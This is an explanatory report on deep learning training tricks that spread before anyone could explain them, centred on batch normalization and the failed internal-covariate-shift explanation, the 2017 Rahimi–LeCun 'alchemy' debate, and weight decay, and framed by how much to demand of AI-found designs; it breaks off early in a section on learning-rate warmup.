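# Unexplained deep learning tricks found by humans, and what they imply for designs found by AI

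## What an unexplained training trick is

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Most current systems for language, images and speech use it. Building one takes many small decisions about the network's structure and how to train it, and engineers have made a large share of them by trying things out and keeping whatever raised the score. Even Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), who argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory is on its way, describe today's training methods as "discovered largely through trial and error". Some of these methods later got a good explanation, while others got a wrong one or none. AI systems have now begun to propose methods of the same sort, so the record of human-found methods can help people decide how much they should know about a design before they use it.

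### Training a network

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. The formula consists of layers. A layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds an offset b, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function φ, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero:

h = φ(Wx + b)

The numbers in h are the layer's activations, which are the input to the next layer. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to one matrix multiplication, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything new.

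Training means adjusting the weights. The loss, L(θ), is a single number that measures how badly the network with weights θ does on a set of examples. The gradient, ∇L(θ), gives for every weight the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. So the basic training step moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old))

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A toy model with one weight θ and a loss of (θ − 3)² shows why it matters. Training starts at θ = 0, where the gradient is −6. With η = 0.1 the weight moves to 0.6, then to 1.08, and closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3 at every step. With η = 1.1 it jumps to 6.6, then back to −1.32, and each jump lands further from 3 than the last. The safe range for η is easy to work out in this model, but nobody can work it out from the formula alone for a network with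 billions of weights. Practitioners fall back on search, hand tuning and intuition, as Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*.

Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take too long, so each step uses a batch, which is a small random sample of the examples. Its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset. Most deep networks now also contain residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output: y = x + F(x). The part that computes F(x) is the residual branch. If F(x) is close to zero, the block passes its input along almost unchanged, so engineers can stack a hundred such blocks without forcing the signal through a hundred complete transformations.

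### From a benchmark gain to a default

Suppose a researcher changes one of these pieces, say the order of two operations inside a block, and the network scores a point higher on a benchmark, which is a fixed dataset, task and scoring method. The researcher publishes the change, and other groups copy it to get the same gain. Public code makes copying easy. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) mentions the well-maintained repositories that hold working implementations of a wide variety of networks. Eventually the maintainers of a software library build the change in, often with a preset value, and people use it without having decided to.

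No one needs to know why the change helps at any stage of this process. According to Nguyen, researchers use benchmarks as the filter, refining and scaling up the techniques that raise the score and discarding the rest. Some methods spread even less formally. According to its abstract, *Efficient backprop, neural networks* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 2012) gives some of the tricks that are "rarely exposed in serious technical publications" and offers reasons why they work.

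Deep learning researchers use the word "trick" themselves, and they don't mean it as an insult. In this report, a trick is a change to a network or its training that people adopt because it improves results, before anyone has a tested explanation of why it works. Such a method was still a trick when people adopted it, even if a sound explanation came ten years later.

The benchmark filter is less reliable than it looks. Nguyen cites work on the "benchmark lottery", the hypothesis that small changes in the choice of tasks can change how methods rank. He also points out that comparisons between algorithms depend critically on hyperparameters, the settings such as η that people choose by hand. If a team tunes its new method for a month but leaves the old one at its default values, a one-point gain may come from the tuning.

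### Four things "we understand it" can mean

People who disagree about whether anyone understands a method are often talking about different achievements. Four are worth keeping apart.

A design is readable if a skilled person can tell from the code or formula what it computes. It is tested if someone has shown that it works on stated tasks, removed its parts one at a time to see what each contributes (an ablation), and checked it on data not used to choose it. It is predictable if people can say in advance where it will help and where it will fail. It is explained if an account of why it works has survived experiments that could have refuted it.

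Nguyen divides scientific understanding of AI along similar lines, into reproducibility, predictability and explainability, and his examples show that one can advance well ahead of another. Scaling laws are curves that relate a network's final loss to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. They hold across many orders of magnitude, so a company can forecast the loss of an expensive training run before paying for it. Good explanations of what the larger network will do, or why, have lagged behind. Conversely, learning theory has theorems that bound a network's error on new examples. These bounds are too loose to forecast a score, but they help explain why more data usually improves generalization.

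The last of the four is the hardest to establish, though the easiest to claim, because people can find a plausible story for almost any method that works. Nguyen observes that several explanations often fit the same behaviour of a network, and that many of them are proposed after the fact. According to *Research for Practice*, a column in the magazine *Queue*, a good machine-learning paper addresses this by clearly separating intuition from conclusions that evidence supports, and by describing experiments that consider and rule out alternative hypotheses. A story that nobody has tried to refute may be right, but it does not yet count as an explanation in the sense used here.

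Weight decay makes a good small example. In its simplest form it adds one factor to the training step:

θ(new) = (1 − ηλ)θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old))

With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, each step of weight decay shrinks every weight by one ten-thousandth of its value before applying the gradient. Anyone who can follow the formula can see what weight decay does. It is also easy to test, because the ablation only requires setting λ to zero. Engineers use weight decay on leading networks, from image classifiers to language models.

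In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) conclude that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regularizer, and that it helps by changing the course of training. The textbook explanation is that it works as a regularizer: small weights give smoother functions, which fit less of the noise in the training data. Weight decay should then make the fit to the training data slightly worse and improve results on new data. But in language models, which pass over their data roughly once, the researchers found that it lowered the training loss and made training more stable. They attribute this to a balance between bias and variance in the noisy optimization. In image networks, which go over the same data many times, they say weight decay strengthens a regularizing effect that batch-by-batch training already has.

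So one short line of code has at least two proposed mechanisms, depending on where people use it, and its effects still surprise researchers. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, studied language models that were trained further for particular tasks after their main training. Models trained with stronger weight decay gained more from this second phase, and a model that looked worse after the first phase could end up better after the second. A team that chose λ by the usual measure, the base model's loss on held-out text, might therefore choose badly. Han and colleagues also found that weight decay reduced overfitting on the training data. This seems to conflict somewhat with the verdict of D'Angelo and colleagues, although the two could both hold if weight decay reduces overfitting by altering the training dynamics. Weight decay is readable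 and well tested, but its effects are only partly predictable, and researchers are still proposing new explanations for them.

### The design and the weights

The usual complaint that neural networks are black boxes is about their weights, not about training tricks. Training begins with random numbers and ends with millions or billions of adjusted ones, and nobody can simply read off from them why the network labelled a certain photograph a cow. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown", meaning that researchers do not choose the weights and so typically do not know how a model does its task. People do write down the design, which includes the architecture, the loss, the update rule, the learning-rate schedule and any tricks used with them.

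A training trick and a trained network's weights can each be opaque without the other. A network trained with only plain gradient steps can still have weights that nobody can interpret, and an unexplained trick may help train a network small enough to understand completely. Even a full account of how one trained network recognizes cows would not explain why a certain trick makes networks in general train faster.

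Confusing the two has made some compatible claims look like disagreements. Duede and Davey write that there is nothing mysterious about how users train deep learning models, and that only the trained network is opaque. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, holds that the training algorithm is not transparent either. He points out that mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution. They have no such proof for deep networks, do not understand how the optimization procedures work, and cannot guarantee beforehand that the procedures will work on a new problem. Both claims are true, because Duede and Davey mean that the training procedure is readable, while Lipton means that it is neither predictable nor explained.

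The study of weights is now its own discipline, interpretability research. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) covers the workings of trained networks and leaves out what it calls the much broader field of understanding the general method, which includes tricks. Simon and colleagues stress that researchers who study the general method have a large advantage, because they know the exact equations that govern training and can record every weight, activation and gradient along the way. Training is still too complex for them to explain, because architecture, data and learning rule interact, and the outcome depends in subtle ways on the hyperparameters.

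### The alchemy exchange of 2017

Practitioners had complained about this among themselves for years. It became a public argument on 5 December 2017 at one of the field's main conferences, then called NIPS. Ali Rahimi, then at Google, and Benjamin Recht received the conference's Test of Time award (NIPS, 2017) for an older paper on kernel machines, a family of methods with much firmer theory than neural networks. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy.

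Rahimi's comparison to alchemy allowed for methods that work. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports his point that alchemists gave the world metallurgy, glass-making and medicines, but also believed they could turn base metals into gold. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes his worry that, while alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing services, engineers were now building systems that govern health care and public debate, which ought to rest on verifiable knowledge.

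One of his examples was batch normalization. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy had proposed rescaling the inputs of each layer during training, batch by batch, to a common average and spread. Their reason was that as the earlier layers learn, the distribution of inputs reaching a later layer keeps changing, which they called internal covariate shift. This forces engineers to use low learning rates and choose the starting weights with care. The method spread widely, but the explanation later failed when researchers tested it. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), posted after the conference, Rahimi and Recht maintained that nobody understood batch normalization, but apologized because Rahimi, panicking on stage, had skipped the sentence saying that it works amazingly well.

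The talk also criticised gradient descent itself, giving examples of training that failed when it should not have. In one, a change in how a program rounded numbers had ruined a training run. A colleague found that the new rounding had turned a setting of Adam, a popular refinement of the gradient step, from 0.999 into exactly 1, which made the program divide by zero. Rahimi and Recht accepted that this was an ordinary software bug. Another example, a two-layer network on which gradient descent did not settle at a minimum, drew the objection that the problem was absurdly lopsided, with a condition number (the ratio between its most and least sensitive directions) of 10²⁰. Rahimi and Recht reran it at 10⁵ and reported similar behaviour.

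Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. Understanding is good, he wrote, but so is inventing new methods and "yes, new tricks", and the invention nearly always comes first. Lenses and telescopes preceded optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, and the airplane preceded aerodynamics. He likened criticizing engineers for working ahead of theory to criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot. He argued that theory lags because theorists tend to study simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only after it becomes important in practice.

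LeCun also thought the complaint was dangerous because of what had happened earlier in the field. Neural networks had worked well in many situations, he argued, but researchers dropped them for more than ten years because training was not guaranteed to converge. They turned instead to methods they could prove things about. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light while knowing they were somewhere else.

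Rahimi replied within hours in *Response to Yann LeCun*. He granted that alchemical methods matter, since they speed people up and fix immediate problems, and he expressed deep respect for people who have the knack. He saw the problem as one of pedagogy rather than theory, and said that "math for math's sake won't help". Experts discuss whole models at once, and newcomers cannot tell which piece does what. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let people pass an insight on. The addendum criticizes experimental practice more sharply, arguing that empiricism had come to mean beating benchmarks and that researchers should follow the experimental physicist, who isolates one effect at a time. It calls for more effort at justification but says the aim is not to slow invention down.

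By this point the two sides had moved much closer. LeCun's examples of telescopes and steam engines are an argument against forbidding a method until theory can explain it, but Rahimi and Recht were not proposing that. His story about the lost decade is a stronger objection, because it describes harm done by a standard that was actually applied. But that standard was proof of convergence, and neural networks might well have met the one that the addendum proposes, which is careful controlled experiment.

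LeCun still disagreed on a narrower point. Synced reports that he conceded simple theorems are good but doubted there would be any specific to neural networks, just as nobody has a general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity. If a network's useful behaviour arises only when all its parts work together, small experiments on isolated parts may teach little. An observation in the addendum gives this some support. Practitioners adjust their architectures until gradient descent can fit them, so the models in use are those that happen to suit the optimizer, and a faster optimizer can then give worse results on new data. Rahimi and Recht see this as bad engineering that needs fixing, but it could also be a sign that the parts cannot be fully understood separately.

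Later writers have divided along the same line. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post on the theory blog Windows on Theory, agrees that LeCun is in one sense very right, but argues that someone who wants to map the terrain rather than find the keys should start where it is easiest to see. In a later lecture, summarized in *A Reflection on Learning from Data* (2021), LeCun defended trial and error as legitimate though inefficient, and insisted that deep learning needs a theory. Nguyen thinks it is too hasty to call deep learning alchemy, since medicine also works with incomplete accounts of its mechanisms and nobody calls it alchemy. But he sees a real difference in deep learning, where researchers often cannot tell whether to look for the cause of an effect in single neurons, in how layers interact, in the optimization or in the data.

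AI systems and automated searches now find tricks too, whereas everyone in the 2017 argument assumed that people invent them. An AI-found design is an architecture, algorithm or training recipe that an AI system or an automated search has proposed and selected, whoever set the goal. One question is whether such designs differ in kind from what engineers have always made, or continue the same practice faster and in greater numbers. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) reports that the strongest methods designed by AI agents in its tests mostly recombined choices that humans had already made, which suggests continuity, though only for the tasks it covered. The other question is which legibility demands people may make, meaning requirements that a design be readable, tested, predictable, explained, or some combination of these before it is used. The parity argument is that AI-found designs should face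 no stricter demand than human tricks have had to meet, so how permissive that standard is depends on what people have required of human tricks.

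## Batch normalization: an explanation that failed its test

When Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015, they put their explanation for it, that it reduces internal covariate shift, in the paper's title. Rahimi used the method as one of his examples in 2017. In 2018, *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, by Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, tested the explanation separately from the method, which by then had more than 6,000 citations.

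### What the method computes

Take one activation inside a network and write down its value for each of the m examples in a batch: x₁, x₂, and so on up to xₘ. Batch normalization subtracts the batch mean μ from each value, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a scale γ and a shift β:

x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β

Here σ² is the variance of the values in the batch, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a batch of four images gives the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5 and the squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so the variance is 20/4 = 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24. Ignoring ε, the normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training adjusts γ and β along with the weights. If training set γ to 2.24 and β to 5, the layer would return the original 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the network can still compute every function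 it could compute without the layer.

The result for one image depends on the other images in the batch. The value 4 becomes −0.45 in the batch above, but in a batch with the values 0, 1, 3 and 4 it would become 1.26. This adds some randomness to training, and Ioffe and Szegedy found that it helped networks generalize. After training, engineers replace the batch mean and variance with fixed averages, so a prediction no longer depends on the other images in the batch.

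Multiplying all the values in a batch by the same positive number doesn't change the normalized values. The batch 4, 8, 12 and 16 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4.47, and it gives the same normalized values as 2, 4, 6 and 8.

### The results of 2015

Ioffe and Szegedy tested batch normalization on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with a variant of Inception, a leading image network.

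| Network | Initial learning rate | Steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With batch normalization and other changes | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| The same, with a higher learning rate | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The paper's best-known claim, the same accuracy in 14 times fewer steps, compares the first row with the third. Besides adding batch normalization and raising the learning rate fivefold, Ioffe and Szegedy had changed the third network's training in other ways. They removed two older components, cut the penalty on large weights to a fifth, lowered the learning rate six times faster during training, shuffled the examples more thoroughly and distorted the images less. The shuffling alone raised accuracy by about one percentage point.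 Batch normalization by itself cut the number of steps by somewhat more than half and raised the best accuracy by half a point. That is still a large gain for one added layer type, and batch normalization also made some of the other changes possible. When Ioffe and Szegedy trained the original network at the fivefold higher learning rate, its weights grew until they overflowed the computer's number format.

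### The covariate-shift argument

In statistics, covariate shift is a mismatch between the inputs on which a model learned and the inputs it later has to handle. Ioffe and Szegedy moved the idea inside the network. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When training changes the weights of the earlier layers, the distribution of inputs to a later layer changes.
2. A changing input distribution slows down the later layer's learning.
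3. Batch normalization makes the distribution more stable.
4. Therefore batch normalization speeds up training by making the distribution more stable.

Nobody disputes the first premise, because a later layer's inputs are the earlier layers' outputs. Ioffe and Szegedy argued for the second by analogy. A gradient step on the upper half of a network is the same calculation as a step on a separate network that receives the same inputs. Separate networks do better when their inputs keep the same distribution, so the upper half should too. They also described a more concrete mechanism involving the sigmoid, an older nonlinear function that is almost flat for inputs far from zero. If the inputs drift into the flat part, the gradient nearly vanishes and learning stalls. But as they noted, engineers usually avoided this problem by using a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and their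 own main ImageNet networks used it too.

Ioffe and Szegedy checked the third premise on a small network that classified handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 100 activations each. They plotted the distribution of one typical activation in the last hidden layer over the course of training. The distribution shifted without normalization and was much steadier with it. The normalized network also reached higher accuracy. The experiment showed steadier inputs and better training together, but they never varied one while holding the other fixed, which they would have had to do to support their conclusion.

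Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, use the batch normalization paper as their first example of speculation that readers take for explanation. They write that its passages on internal covariate shift appear to state technical facts, from the abstract onwards, but that Ioffe and Szegedy never specify how to measure the change in distribution. Without a measure, it is hard to call the claim true or false. They also object to the name, because covariate shift properly means that the inputs change while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Inside a network, the correct answer for a given input generally does not stay the same, because once an earlier layer has changed, the same activation values can come from quite different images.

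They ask only that researchers label their intuitions as intuitions, which would have left Ioffe and Szegedy free to publish theirs. They praise the paper that introduced dropout, which switches off random activations during training, for keeping its long speculation about sexual reproduction in a section headed "Motivation". They also list places where their own earlier papers did what they criticize.

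### Putting the shift back in

Santurkar and colleagues ran the experiment that the original argument lacked. They trained a VGG network, a standard design for images, on the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs. It reached a test accuracy of 83% with batch normalization and 80% without. Then they built a third version that kept batch normalization but added random noise immediately after it.

At every training step, the program randomly drew a new shift between −0.5 and 0.5 and a new scale between 1 and 1.25 for each normalized activation, and varied both slightly between examples. A normalized value of 1.34 could become 2.0 at one step and 0.9 at the next. The program applied this noise just before the nonlinear function, where Ioffe and Szegedy had wanted the inputs to be stable.

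The noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary normalized network and much better than the network without normalization, even though its activations were less stable than those of either. If stability were the source of the benefit, the noisy network should have lost most of it. The noise was strong enough to matter, because the network without normalization failed to train at all when Santurkar and colleagues added the same amount to it.

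A defender of the original account could point out that this noise varies around a fixed average, so later layers can settle on weights that suit that average. Ioffe and Szegedy had in mind a drift that a layer has to follow, which the experiment does not quite imitate. Still, the experiment rules out the simpler claim that unstable means and variances by themselves slow training.

Santurkar and colleagues also tried centring the activations and then dividing them by a different measure of size, such as the sum of their absolute values or the largest absolute value. These variants don't hold the variance fixed, and the distributions shifted more than in a network with no normalization. Performance was still comparable to batch normalization, and in one of the test networks, dividing by the sum of absolute values worked better.

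### The changed definition

Santurkar and colleagues also examined whether batch normalization reduces the shift at all. When they plotted the activations of the VGG network over time, they found only a marginal difference in stability between the versions with and without normalization. They then proposed their own measure of the shift, based on gradients.

For a given layer and training step, let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's weights, with every layer as it currently stands. Let G′ be the same gradient after all the layers below have taken their step, while the layer itself and those above it have not moved. The internal covariate shift is then the length of the difference:

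‖G − G′‖

The difference between G and G′ measures how far changes in the layers below have altered what the layer should do next. If the difference is large, the layer is taking a step that its new inputs no longer justify. This captures the worry behind the original argument fairly well.

They measured this in the VGG network and in a 25-layer linear network, which is 25 small matrices multiplied together and so has no nonlinear functions to affect the measurement. They trained the linear network on all 1,000 of its synthetic examples at every step to remove batch noise as well. In the VGG network, normalization left the shift about the same or made it worse. The linear network had almost no shift without normalization. With normalization, G and G′ were nearly uncorrelated, yet the network trained far better. In their conference poster, Santurkar and colleagues are a little more cautious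 about the VGG network, describing the changes with and without normalization as similar.

The peer reviews, which NIPS (2018) made public, contain a good objection to this part. One reviewer pointed out that by "shift" Ioffe and Szegedy had meant a change in the distribution of a layer's inputs, which batch normalization reduces simply because of how it works. The reviewer found it a bit strange to use a different definition and conclude that batch normalization does not reduce the shift at all. Another reviewer thought the evidence on distributions was too qualitative, because the main plots give only a rough idea of how fast the means and variances change.

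The first objection weakens the claim that batch normalization fails to reduce internal covariate shift, which now holds only for the gradient-based definition. It doesn't affect the results with alternative normalizations or the noise experiment, where the researchers directly disturbed the means and variances, in line with the original definition. The causal claim is therefore doubtful under either definition. Santurkar and colleagues increased the shift as originally defined and kept the benefit, and there was often no reduction in the gradient-based shift to explain the benefit.

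The range of networks tested was narrow, though. A third reviewer asked about more modern designs such as residual networks. Santurkar and colleagues had left residual networks out on purpose, because residual connections seem to bring some of the same benefits as batch normalization and would have made the comparison harder to interpret.

### A smoother loss

Santurkar and colleagues proposed an explanation of their own, that batch normalization makes the loss smoother as a function of the weights. They meant this in two senses. A function f is L-Lipschitz if

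|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L‖a − b‖ for all a and b,

so L is a limit on how steep it can be. A function is β-smooth if its gradient obeys the same kind of limit, with β in place of L, so β limits how quickly the slope can change. The toy loss (θ − 3)² has a slope that changes by 2 for each unit of θ, and gradient steps on it diverge once η exceeds 1. A loss with half the curvature would tolerate learning rates up to 2. If normalization lowers β, then, larger steps become safe.

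To check this, they paused training at various points, moved different distances along the gradient, and recorded the loss and the new gradient at each distance. Without normalization, the loss varied widely across these distances, especially early in training. The gradient also changed by close to two orders of magnitude more than it did with normalization.

They backed the measurements with theorems about adding one normalization layer after a linear layer. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the linear layer's m outputs in the plain network, ĝ for the same gradient in the normalized network, and **1** for a list of m ones. Then

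‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · (‖g‖² − ⟨**1**, g⟩²/m − ⟨g, x̂⟩²/m)

where the angle brackets multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The two subtracted terms have a simple meaning. Adding 1 to each of the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 does not change their normalized values, and neither does spreading them further apart in proportion. The loss cannot respond to either change, so the gradient loses its components in those two directions and gets shorter. The factor in front shortens it further when σ is larger than γ, which Santurkar and colleagues say tends to be true in practice.

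This account is much better supported than the one it replaced, because it has definitions, measurements and proofs. Networks with batch normalization or the alternative normalizations are smoother and train better, but the experiments have a familiar gap, since none of them changed the smoothness while leaving everything else alone. One reviewer also wanted an explicit link between smoothness and successful training. The theorem covers one layer at one step, and does not establish that a whole training run will finish sooner.

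### Learning rates, scale and sharpness

*Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists other mechanisms that researchers have proposed, including steadier gradient flow, less sensitivity to the starting weights, automatic tuning of the learning rate and reduced sharpness. In residual networks, normalization also shrinks the residual branches relative to the input that bypasses them. Several of these explanations could be true at once, so it helps to ask what each one predicts.

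Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues argued in *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) that most of the benefit comes from the larger learning rates that normalization permits. With batch normalization, their 110-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 in 165 passes over the data at an initial learning rate of 0.1. Without it, they had to lower the rate to 0.0001, and training took about 2,400 passes and gave lower accuracy. When they trained the normalized network at 0.0001 too, it performed no better than the unnormalized one, as expected if the learning rate is what matters.

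They also found that high learning rates fail without normalization because too large a step makes activations grow from layer to layer until the loss explodes. Batch normalization prevents this by resetting the activations at each layer. A network normalized only at its last layer could train at rates up to 0.03 and got about two-thirds of the gain in accuracy. When they updated the mean and variance only at every second batch, the network could no longer tolerate high rates. Their explanation for the better accuracy is less direct. Larger steps are noisier, and they cite earlier work suggesting that noise steers training towards solutions that generalize well.

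The 2015 results don't fit the strongest version of this account, because batch normalization alone more than halved the number of training steps needed with the learning rate unchanged. The VGG network also gained three points of accuracy from normalization when the learning rate was 0.1 both with and without it. Larger learning rates seem to explain much of the benefit in very deep networks and less of it in other networks.

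Bjorck and colleagues argue that the success of batch normalization can be explained without internal covariate shift, though they don't deny that the shift exists. They cite a method that chooses the starting weights so that every layer begins with normalized outputs. The method doesn't stop the distributions from drifting afterwards, yet it performs only slightly worse than batch normalization. Like Lipton and Steinhardt, they complain that internal covariate shift is defined so vaguely that it is hard to falsify.

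Batch normalization tunes the learning rate automatically because of how its arithmetic works. Let w be the weights that feed one normalized activation. Doubling w doubles that activation's value for every example in the batch, and normalization cancels the doubling, so the loss L stays the same and L(2w) = L(w). The gradient at 2w is half as long, because the same change in output now needs twice the change in weights. Only the direction of w affects the output, so what matters is how far a step turns w. At 2w, the step is half as long and the vector is twice as long, so the step turns it only a quarter as far, which makes the effective learning rate a quarter of what it was.

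Moving along w itself does not change the loss, so the gradient is at right angles to w, and by Pythagoras each plain gradient step makes the weights longer:

‖w(new)‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖∇L‖²

Suppose w has length 1 and η is so large that a step has length 3. The new length is √10, so the effective learning rate drops to a tenth, which corrects it for the steps that follow. Arora, Li and Lyu analysed this tuning in 2018. In plain gradient training, doubling the initial w and quadrupling η should leave the course of training unchanged, with w twice as long throughout. Weight decay also cannot make such a layer's function simpler by shrinking w. The shrinking only raises the effective learning rate, which agrees with the finding of D'Angelo and colleagues that weight decay works by changing how training proceeds.

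Ioffe and Szegedy had already described most of this in 2015. In a passage on learning rates, they showed that rescaling the weights does not change the output and that larger weights get smaller gradients. They expected this to stabilize the growth of the weights. This part of the paper has held up, but it is a calculation about step sizes and does not by itself explain why the trained network is more accurate.

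Lyu and colleagues (2022), among others, address that second question by studying sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upward around the weights that training reaches. Zhu and colleagues write that reducing sharpness contributes to better generalization. If so, a normalized network should do better on new data than an unnormalized one that fits the training data equally well.

### Transformers without normalization

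Most of these accounts concern batch normalization in image networks. Transformers, the architecture of today's language models, mostly use layer normalization or a simplified version of it. Layer normalization uses the same formula as batch normalization, but computes the mean and variance from the activations of a single token, such as a piece of a word, instead of a batch. Zhu and colleagues, including LeCun, showed that many Transformers can do without layer normalization.

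They plotted the outputs of layer normalization against its inputs in three trained Transformers, for images, speech and image generation. In the deeper layers the points formed an S-shaped curve, much like the function tanh, which is nearly straight around zero and levels off towards −1 and 1. Subtracting and dividing are linear operations, but the plot curves because each token is divided by its own standard deviation. A token with the activations −1, 0 and 1 becomes −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so does a token with −50, 0 and 50. Since inputs of 1 and 50 can both come out as 1.22, a plot of all tokens together flattens at the ends.

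Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced each normalization layer with a function they call Dynamic Tanh:

y = γ · tanh(αx) + β

α is learned, and γ and β do the same job as before. The function treats each activation separately and computes no mean or variance. On ImageNet, a standard image Transformer scored 82.5% with Dynamic Tanh and 82.3% with layer normalization, and a larger one scored 83.6% with Dynamic Tanh and 83.1% with layer normalization. In language models of 7 to 70 billion weights, the final training losses were within 0.01 of those of the normalized versions. The largest image generator did somewhat worse with Dynamic Tanh.

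Training with α but without the tanh reached 61% accuracy on ImageNet and then diverged. Removing α instead lowered accuracy by about 1.4 points. During training, α stayed close to one divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, so it partly normalized them, though with a single value for all tokens. The replacement also required some tuning, since the language models needed an extra learned scale after the first layer and carefully chosen starting values for α, with smaller values for wider networks.

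The original explanation does little to explain Dynamic Tanh, which doesn't hold the mean or variance fixed. The scale invariance argument is also weaker here, because doubling the inputs changes tanh(αx) unless α halves. The theorem about the two missing directions doesn't apply either, though the loss might be smooth for some other reason. Bjorck and colleagues' finding about exploding activations fits best, because tanh limits the size of every activation and training collapsed without that limit.

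Two methods that avoid normalization by adjusting only the network's starting point scored 77.2% and 74.1% on the smaller image Transformer, well below layer normalization. A method that limits the weights throughout training scored 82.5%, and Dynamic Tanh, with its learning rate tuned for this comparison, scored 82.8%. A safe starting point is evidently not enough for this network, and something must also constrain it during training.

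These results apply to layer normalization. In preliminary tests, Dynamic Tanh did not work well as a replacement for batch normalization in classic residual networks, although other researchers had already trained such networks without normalization by combining several techniques. Layer and batch normalization share a formula but may help for partly different reasons, so a single explanation may not cover both.

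Later work has explored other functions. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives a related function that handles extreme values more like layer normalization does. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that a large-scale search found a function that outperformed both layer normalization and Dynamic Tanh.

### What the wrong explanation cost

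The failed explanation did little harm to people who only used batch normalization, because Ioffe and Szegedy had measured its gains directly and their practical advice, to raise the learning rate, was sound.

The explanation influenced later designs. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) presents a method designed specifically to address internal covariate shift without batch statistics, and Bjorck and colleagues cite a 2017 paper whose title offers "linked neurons" as a solution to the problem. Neither design was necessarily bad. *Normalization Propagation* also addressed real defects of batch normalization, which cannot work with a batch of one and relies on unrepresentative averages early in training. Ioffe and Szegedy also used the theory to recommend where to put the layer. They favored placing it just before the nonlinear function, arguing that normalizing after it would not eliminate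 the shift. Yet *An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm* (2023) observes that the layer improves results wherever engineers place it.

The same 2023 paper still calls internal covariate shift "a known issue for deep neural nets", five years after the noise experiment. Lipton and Steinhardt quote an earlier paper that says it is well known that the shift makes deep networks hard to optimize. They also found that a Google Scholar search for "covariate shift", an established term in statistics, listed the batch normalization paper first. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) handles the claim better than some of the research literature. It says that the original motivation seems not to be valid, and that it deserves no more criticism than the thousands of similarly vague claims researchers publish every year.

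None of these works describes a network that performed worse because its designers believed in internal covariate shift. Any harm from that belief more likely lies in designs that nobody tried. An engineer who took the explanation literally would have had no reason to test a normalization that makes the distributions less stable, or a tanh that never computes a mean, and both work.

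## Learning-rate warmup: several partial explanations

Learning-rate warmup means starting training at a small learning rate and raising it to a planned peak over the first steps. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) calls it standard in language-model training, including for the largest systems, although engineers still set its length mostly by rule of thumb. Batch normalization came with one explanation, which failed when researchers tested it, but researchers have proposed at least five for warmup, and each seems to be right about some networks or optimizers.

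### From workaround to default

One early use of warmup was a workaround for a single network. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained a series of residual networks on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1. This worked for networks of up to 56 layers, but the rate was slightly too large for a 110-layer network to start learning. They trained that network at 0.01 until its training error fell below 80%, which took about 400 steps, and then raised the rate to 0.1. A footnote adds that without warmup the network took several passes over the data to start learning but reached similar accuracy, so warmup only saved some time. Three months later, in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), the same team remarked that their redesigned residual block did not need warmup, but they kept using it in their CIFAR experiments.

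Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, had a more pressing need for warmup. They wanted to train a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet in one hour instead of 29 by spreading each batch over 256 processors, which meant raising the batch size from 256 images to 8,192. They used a linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by the same factor k as the batch size, in this case 32. The rule assumes that the gradient hardly changes over k small steps, so one step with k times the rate ends up in about the same place.

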